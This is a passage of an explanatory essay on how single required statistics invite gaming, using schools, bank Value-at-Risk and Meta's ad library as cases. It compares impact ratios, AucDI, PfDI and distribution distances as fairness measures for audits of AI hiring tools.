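Under the No Child Left Behind Act, officials judged American schools by a required statistic, the share of students who passed, so a student's progress counted only if it carried them over the pass mark.

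Suppose 100 students' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the pass mark is 50. About 19 students score between 45 and 50. If extra teaching raises each of their scores by five points, the pass rate goes from 50% to 69%. If the 19 weakest students gain five points instead, the pass rate stays at 50%. The average score rises by about one point either way.

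In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach tested whether schools responded to this incentive by comparing Chicago fifth-graders before and after a school district reform in 1996 and the federal law in 2002. After both reforms, reading and mathematics scores rose for students in the middle of the range. Roughly the bottom fifth gained nothing, and the evidence for the strongest students was mixed. The pattern suggests that where the pass mark was set influenced which children got their teachers' attention.

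These schools didn't falsify anything, and the students in the middle did learn more, or at least score better. Similarly, if a vendor improved its model only for people near the median, its published ratio would be correct and some applicants would be better off, but those competing for the top places would see no change.

### Banks and the losses beyond the cut-off

Banks have for decades reported a single quantile of their losses, called Value-at-Risk (VaR). It is the loss a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days, such as 1%. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, allowed banks to use VaR to calculate the capital they need against trading losses.

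VaR doesn't depend on how large the losses beyond its cut-off are. For example, a trade might earn $100,000 on 99.5% of days and lose $50 million on the others. It would lose money on average, but its 99% VaR would show no loss, because the bad days are rarer than one in a hundred. A trader with a VaR limit could therefore make such trades freely.

Changing the model can also change the figure. In January 2012, after JPMorgan had exceeded its value-at-risk (VaR) limit, the bank adopted a new VaR model for the office whose trades later lost about $6 billion. It reported the office's average first-quarter VaR as $67 million. In May it went back to the old model and restated the figure as $129 million. The bank's own investigation found spreadsheet errors in the new model, so it is hard to say how much of the drop came from a wish for a lower number and how much from mistakes.

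In 2016 the Basel Committee decided to replace VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. For the imaginary trade, expected shortfall is about $10 million, while VaR is zero. If losses follow a bell curve, the two measures are almost the same, with expected shortfall at 2.34 standard deviations and 99% VaR at 2.33. They differ when rare losses are unusually large, which is when VaR is most misleading. But expected shortfall is harder to check because it depends on a few extreme days, just as an impact ratio for the top 1% depends on a few people.

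### How much direct evidence there is

The clearest reported case of a company shaping what a regulator sees on a platform involves Meta's Ad Library, a public database that regulators use to find fraudulent advertisements. Godinot and colleagues describe a 2025 Reuters investigation, which reported that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam advertisements that came up. The regulators then found fewer scams, although Meta hadn't introduced a general check on advertisers. The case involved search results rather than a required statistic, but Meta knew the test in advance and adjusted to it, which is what audit researchers worry about.

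Other episodes may have been accidental. Researchers found errors in data that Meta had shared with them, and critics found that Facebook's algorithm had changed during a separate study of political polarisation. Lafargue and colleagues compare audit manipulation to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company did intend to deceive, programming its cars to pollute less when they detected an emissions test.

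Public accounts of hiring audits describe poor methods, such as random test scores and guessed demographic data, and some auditors say clients withheld bad results. There is no proven public case of a vendor altering scores near the median or trying samples until one gave a good figure. This is only weak evidence that vendors don't do these things, because a published summary wouldn't reveal either practice and New York's regulator rarely looks beyond the summary.

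The incentive to adjust a figure is also weaker than it was for schools and banks. New York sets no minimum ratio, and an employer can leave a bad result unpublished at little risk. If a regulator enforced a minimum of 0.8, vendors would have more to gain from moving 44 people across the median.

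## Reporting more than one number

Exchanging 22 pairs raised group B's ratio to 0.81 at the median but left it at 0.41 for the top 10%. Reporting both ratios would have shown the mismatch. A vendor that has to report ratios at several cut-offs must improve its scores at all of them. Some statistics cover every cut-off at once. The table applies the main alternatives to the original groups A and B, whose mean scores are 50 and 48.

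| Alternative | What it measures | Result for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio at the operating cut-off | Impact ratio where the employer actually draws the line | 0.70 if the employer selects 10% |
| Ratios at several cut-offs | Points along the impact-ratio curve | 0.85, 0.78, 0.70 and 0.66 for the top 50%, 25%, 10% and 5% |
| AucDI | Average height of the curve | 0.84 |
| PfDI | Share of cut-offs where the ratio is at least 0.8 | 0.68 |
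| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | Largest gap in pass rates at any cut-off | 8 percentage points |
| Wasserstein distance | Average gap between people at the same percentile of their groups | 2 points on the score scale |

All of them require each person's score and group. Only the operating cut-off requires anything more.

### The cut-off an employer uses

If an employer applies one cut-off, the ordinary impact ratio at that cut-off describes what happened to the applicants. But a vendor's clients use different cut-offs. Suppose three clients each receive 1,000 applications from A and 1,000 from B, and select 50%, 10% and 5% of their applicants. Their ratios are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.66. If the auditor pools the decisions, the clients together select 717 people from A and 583 from B, a ratio of 0.81. The pooled ratio hides the lower ratios of the two stricter clients because the most lenient client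 selected most of these people.

An auditor can avoid this by reporting each client's ratio separately. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that auditors could also be required to publish the cut-offs employers set, in a standard document like those developers use to describe datasets and models. Neither step helps when a recruiter reads the scores without applying a cut-off.

### Several cut-offs, with margins of error

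A table of ratios at fixed shares of applicants, such as the four that Credo AI requested, needs no information from clients. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) gives this approach a formal basis. It defines parity as every group having the same share of people below each chosen cut-off as the whole population. If the cut-offs include every possible score, the groups' whole score distributions must be equal. An auditor can therefore start with one cut-off and add rows to the table to get closer to comparing whole distributions.

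Each added row further up the scale rests on fewer people, so it needs a margin of error. An approximate 95% confidence interval for an impact ratio runs from the ratio divided by k to the ratio multiplied by k, where

k = exp(1.96 × √[(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)]),

p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, and n₁ and n₂ are their sizes.

| Share selected | B's ratio | Interval with 500 people per group | Interval with 5,000 per group |
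|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.75–0.97 | 0.82–0.89 |
| 25% | 0.78 | 0.62–0.96 | 0.72–0.83 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.48–1.03 | 0.62–0.79 |
| 5% | 0.66 | 0.38–1.15 | 0.56–0.79 |

With 500 people per group, the audit is too small to distinguish B's ratio for the top 10% from equal treatment. With 5,000 per group, the whole interval lies below 0.8. In the department's "culture fit" example, the women's ratio of 0.82 has an interval of 0.60 to 1.12, so the data are consistent with either a serious disparity or a small advantage for women.

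These intervals account only for chance, not for applicants whose sex or race is unknown. Accounting for them requires the separate bounds that Gerchick and colleagues calculated. The intervals are also somewhat too favourable when the auditor picks the comparison group because it had the highest rate.

### Averaging the curve

Filippi and colleagues proposed two statistics that reduce the whole impact-ratio curve to one number. If p is the share of applicants rejected and IR(p) is a group's impact ratio at that point, then

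AucDI = ∫ IR(p) π(p) dp,

PfDI = ∫ 1[IR(p) ≥ 0.8] π(p) dp,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The expression in square brackets counts as 1 when the ratio is at least 0.8 and as 0 otherwise. AucDI is the average ratio, and PfDI is the chance that a randomly chosen cut-off meets the four-fifths rule. The weight π(p) expresses how likely an employer is to reject each share of applicants. The researchers used equal weights throughout, although they thought that realistic ones could improve the measures drastically.

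Equal weights give group B an AucDI of 0.84 and a PfDI of 0.68. If the auditor knows that employers select between 5% and 25% of applicants and averages over only that range, AucDI drops to 0.73 and PfDI to zero. Equal weights make B look better because they include cut-offs at which an employer accepts nearly everyone.

### Testing AucDI and PfDI on the recruitment data

Filippi and colleagues published full results for the four comparisons by ethnicity in which the median and the company's cut-off led to different conclusions. Each comparison covered five ethnic groups, giving 20 sets of ratios. At the company's cut-off, four of the 20 ratios were below 0.8. The table shows how many of those four each statistic would identify if the threshold were 0.8 for every statistic.

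| Statistic | Below 0.8 among those four | Below 0.8 among the other 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of means | 0 | 0 |
| Ratio at the median | 1 | 1 |
| AucDI | 2 | 0 |
| PfDI | 4 | 3 |

AucDI performs better than the city's median rule here, but it misses half of the disparities. Under model 3, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.746 at the company's cut-off and an AucDI of 0.828. Under model 5, the figures were 0.775 and 0.839. Both AucDI values are falsely reassuring, although the statistic was designed to prevent this.

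PfDI flags all four but also gives false alarms for three groups that the company's cut-off did not disadvantage by the four-fifths benchmark. Under model 2, Asian candidates had a ratio of 0.912 at that cut-off and a PfDI of 0.50, and White candidates had a ratio of 0.967 and a PfDI of 0.79.

The two statistics differ so much partly because a threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a different gap between groups for each. For two equally large groups whose scores follow bell curves of the same width, AucDI falls below 0.8 when the standardised mean difference, d, passes about 0.26, close to the median rule's limit of 0.28. PfDI does so at about 0.16. The researchers chose 0.8 for both and acknowledged that other thresholds are possible.

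The test covers only hard cases, because its 20 results come from the settings where the median rule had already disagreed with the company's cut-off. Filippi and colleagues recommend calculating several metrics rather than relying on any one.

### How an average cancels opposite disparities

The two groups from the section on averages both have a mean of 50, with standard deviations of 8 and 12. The narrow group has a ratio of 1.00 at every cut-off below 50, where it has the higher selection rate. Above 50 its ratio falls steadily, to about 0.39 when the employer selects 10% of applicants. Its AucDI is still 0.82, which passes, because the high ratios at lenient cut-offs offset the low ones at strict cut-offs. Those high ratios don't help someone who applies to a strict employer.

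If an auditor averages the signed difference between the groups' pass rates across all cut-offs on the score scale, the gaps cancel completely, because that average equals the difference between the groups' mean scores, which is zero here. Averaging the absolute differences instead prevents this and gives the Wasserstein distance, which is 3.2 points for the same two groups.

In *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2023) split the total into the part that disadvantages one group and the part that disadvantages the other. In this example, each part is 1.6 points. Reporting both parts lets readers distinguish a model that consistently favours one group from a model that favours each group at a different end of the scale. A single distance can't show this difference.

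### Distances between distributions

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Wasserstein distances both compare the groups' cumulative curves, F, at each score z:

Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance = largest value of |F_A(z) − F_B(z)|,

Wasserstein distance = ∫ |F_A(z) − F_B(z)| dz.

The first number is the largest vertical gap between the curves. The second is the area between them, which equals the average horizontal gap that education researchers use to compare students at the same percentile.

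The largest vertical gap between A and B is 8 percentage points, at a score of 49. That score is the combined median, where B's impact ratio is 0.85, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance adds nothing to the city's figure in this case. The distance gives little weight to the top of the scale, where a gap of half a percentage point can mean an impact ratio of 0.59. It does come with a significance test, in which a measured gap of 8 points would be significant at the 5% level with about 580 people per group. A non-significant result is inconclusive.

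The Wasserstein distance depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose the vendor squeezes every score between 30 and 70 into the range from 48 to 52 and stretches the two ends to fill the rest. The ranking of candidates doesn't change, so neither does the impact ratio for any given share of applicants selected, but the distance between A and B falls from 2 points to about 0.3. Becker and colleagues, who work for the German credit bureau SCHUFA, warn that a company could hide bias in this way. They propose weighting each cut-off by how many people score near it, so that the result depends only on the ranking. For A and B, this version gives 5.6 percentage points on both scales.

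Franks and Miroshnikov (2025), in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*, write as developers at a US lender who must reduce disparities before anyone has set a cut-off. They allow any weighting of the cut-offs, including one based on how a business is likely to use the score, and any way of comparing the two rates, including the logarithm of their ratio. Their formula uses the share of people at or below the cut-off, which suits a model that predicts default because lenders approve low scores. An auditor of hiring scores needs the share above the cut-off, because the formula would otherwise compare rejection rates.

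### What the newer measures found

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, tested what happens when developers optimise a simple summary. They trained models on US census data with a penalty for any gap between men's and women's average predictions. They compared that gap with the area between the two groups' cumulative curves, which is the Wasserstein distance on a scale from 0 to 100%.

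| Prediction task | Gap in averages, before and after the penalty | Area between curves, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a person is employed | 6.7% → 0.4% | 7.1% → 3.3% |
| Whether income exceeds $50,000 (KDD Census) | 6.0% → 0.9% | 6.0% → 1.0% |

In the employment task, the gap in averages fell by 94%, but the area fell by only 54%. An area of 3.3 with a net gap of 0.4 implies disparities of roughly 1.8 and 1.5 points in opposite directions, so the training had mostly balanced one against the other. In the census income task, the two measures fell together, so a required average doesn't always mislead developers.

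Another method did better on the area measure. It trains the model alongside a second network that learns to guess a person's sex from the predictions, and it rewards the model when the guesses are wrong. In the employment task it cut the area to 1.0%, but accuracy fell from 81.8% to 77.7%, whereas the simple penalty lowered it only to 81.6%. A developer who has to report only the gap in averages has little reason to accept that loss of accuracy.

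Han and colleagues also propose measuring the area between the groups' density curves, which runs from 0 to 2 and doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. However, it ignores how far apart the scores are, so two groups tightly clustered at 50 and 51 get the same maximum value as groups clustered at 10 and 90. It also requires an estimate of each curve's shape, which takes more data. With 100 times as many people, its squared error falls about 40-fold, compared with 100-fold for the area between cumulative curves.

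More complex measures require further choices. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) trains a classifier to predict a person's group from a model's outputs and uses the classifier's AUC to test whether group and outputs are related. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* (2025) examined measures that use classifiers to estimate how common each score is in one group relative to another. The results were highly sensitive to extreme predictions, and different classifiers generally agreed better once the researchers capped predicted probabilities at 0.99. Two auditors with the same data could therefore publish different figures if only one of them capped the probabilities.

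### Results for each position

None of these measures solves the problem of pooling, because an auditor can correctly calculate a curve from a mixture of unrelated jobs. The position-level results of Bommasani and colleagues suggest what a short public summary might contain.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact, after correction for multiple tests | 82 | 47 |
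| Share of the group's applications that went to them | 26% | 15% |
| Extra applications recommended if rates had matched the most favoured group's | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Black applicants met adverse impact in more positions and in a larger share of their applications. Equal rates would have moved forward more additional applications from Asian applicants than from Black applicants, because Asian applicants submitted many more. The two groups would therefore rank in opposite orders depending on whether a summary gave only the number of positions or only the number of these additional applications.

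About 23% of the affected positions, or around 19, accounted for 80% of the adverse impact on Black applicants. A regulator could examine that many one by one.

The same study also measured whether the same people are rejected everywhere, which group comparisons cannot detect. On average, pymetrics models rejected 41.8% of a position's applicants. If each decision were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four, but 10% were. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. This can happen even when every position has an impact ratio of 1.00. Measuring it requires records that link each person's applications across employers, which vendors may have but regulators usually don't. The study therefore suggests that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' data.

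### A public archive in a standard format

Better statistics help only if people can find them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file each audit with the enforcement agency, which would publish them all on one page. Employers would also post audits at a predictable web address that includes the year, and keep the old ones. The files would be machine-readable and include the tool's version number, the date of its first use and the period the data cover.

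They would also require employers to register a compliant audit before using a covered tool, so using one without a registered audit would in itself be a violation. Employers would still decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, unless the rule changed that too.

*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* recommends that audits use only data from the last 12 months of hiring relevant to New York City. This would make audits comparable and current but leave many positions with too few applicants to test.

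*AgentFairBench* proposes that a complete audit should report three figures: the impact ratio, the share of decisions that change when only the name changes, and the gap in scores that can remain when the decisions are equal. The last two require tests on invented profiles, so auditors would need access to the model as well as its records.

### What fuller reporting would cost

The first risk is to applicants' privacy. A company with 20 jobs and 14 combined categories has 280 groups to report, and with 2,000 applicants the average group has about seven people. Suppose only one Native American woman applied for a job, and the company withholds that result to protect her. If it publishes her group's total across all 20 jobs and the results for the other 19, anyone can subtract those results from the total and learn whether the model rejected her. The company could file the full tables with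 the regulator and publish only counts, such as the number of jobs with adverse impact.

Publishing a table for each job would also show competitors how many people applied and how selective the employer was. This is a reason to limit what the public sees, but a weak reason to withhold results from regulators. Bommasani and colleagues worked under an agreement that protected proprietary information and still published results for hundreds of positions without naming the employers. They worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for large platforms.

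Reporting more numbers would also burden readers. The 23 ratios in a full audit become 1,840 if the auditor calculates them at four cut-offs for each of 20 jobs. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that auditors also state an overall finding, following published guidelines. Without such guidelines, vendors and auditors already describe weak audits as passes.

Reporting more figures also gives a vendor more choice about which to emphasize. The vendor of the tool that scored A and B could put the AucDI of 0.84 in its press release and the ratio of 0.70 in an appendix. A rule can limit this by fixing the cut-offs, the weights and the order of presentation before anyone sees the data. Such a rule would lose some accuracy for employers with unusual practices, as the median rule does now.

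No law defines an acceptable curve, and the four-fifths rule covers only the cut-offs that an employer uses. If a regulator required AucDI or PfDI, readers would probably compare the result with 0.8, although that threshold is much stricter for PfDI than for AucDI. A table of ordinary ratios at several cut-offs avoids this problem because readers can compare the row nearest the employer's cut-off with 0.8. It is also harder to misread than either average.

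### Scores and job performance

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and half of each group would do it well. A model gives the two groups identical distributions of scores, and the employer selects the top 50 of each. The impact ratio, AucDI and PfDI are all 1.00, and both distances are zero. But 40 of the 50 selected men would do the job well, compared with 25 of the 50 selected women, because the model's scores for women are no better than chance. The employer therefore selects 80% of the capable men and 50% of the capable women.

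A model can also have a low impact ratio without making errors. If 60% of the men and 42% of the women in a pool hold a licence that the job legally requires, a model that selects exactly the licensed applicants has an impact ratio of 0.70 and makes no mistakes about who is licensed. The disparity comes from a difference in licence rates that the model did not create, whatever its cause.

Becker and colleagues distinguish three conditions for a score. Independence means that all groups have the same distribution of scores, and every statistic in the first table tests this condition. Separation means that people with the same true outcome have the same distribution of scores whatever their group, so capable men and capable women would score alike. Sufficiency means that a given score implies the same chance of success in every group. In general, a score cannot meet two of these conditions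 at once unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal rates of success.

An auditor can use the same distances to check separation by comparing only people with the same outcome. This requires knowing who would have done the job well, but employers observe performance only for the people they hired.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) examines individual decisions instead. The method replaces a person's protected characteristics, and close substitutes for them, with those of the advantaged group, scores the person again and checks whether the decision changes. In a test on census records that used high income as a stand-in for selection, reviewing 5% of the decisions found 55% of the people who were denied a favourable result because of their characteristics, while reviewing by group membership found 6%.

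Correcting those decisions raised the impact ratio but did not close the gap, because features counted as merit in the test, such as education and weekly hours, were related to sex and race. The auditor decides which features count as merit. The method can show that a model penalised someone for a characteristic such as sex or race, but not that education or working hours predict who does the job well.

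An employer could gather some of that evidence by interviewing a random sample of the applicants its model rejected, without telling the interviewers the scores. If the rejected women did as well as the selected women, but the rejected men did worse than the selected men, the model would be failing women, whatever its impact ratio. Interviews measure performance imperfectly, but an employer can interview applicants it would otherwise never have met.
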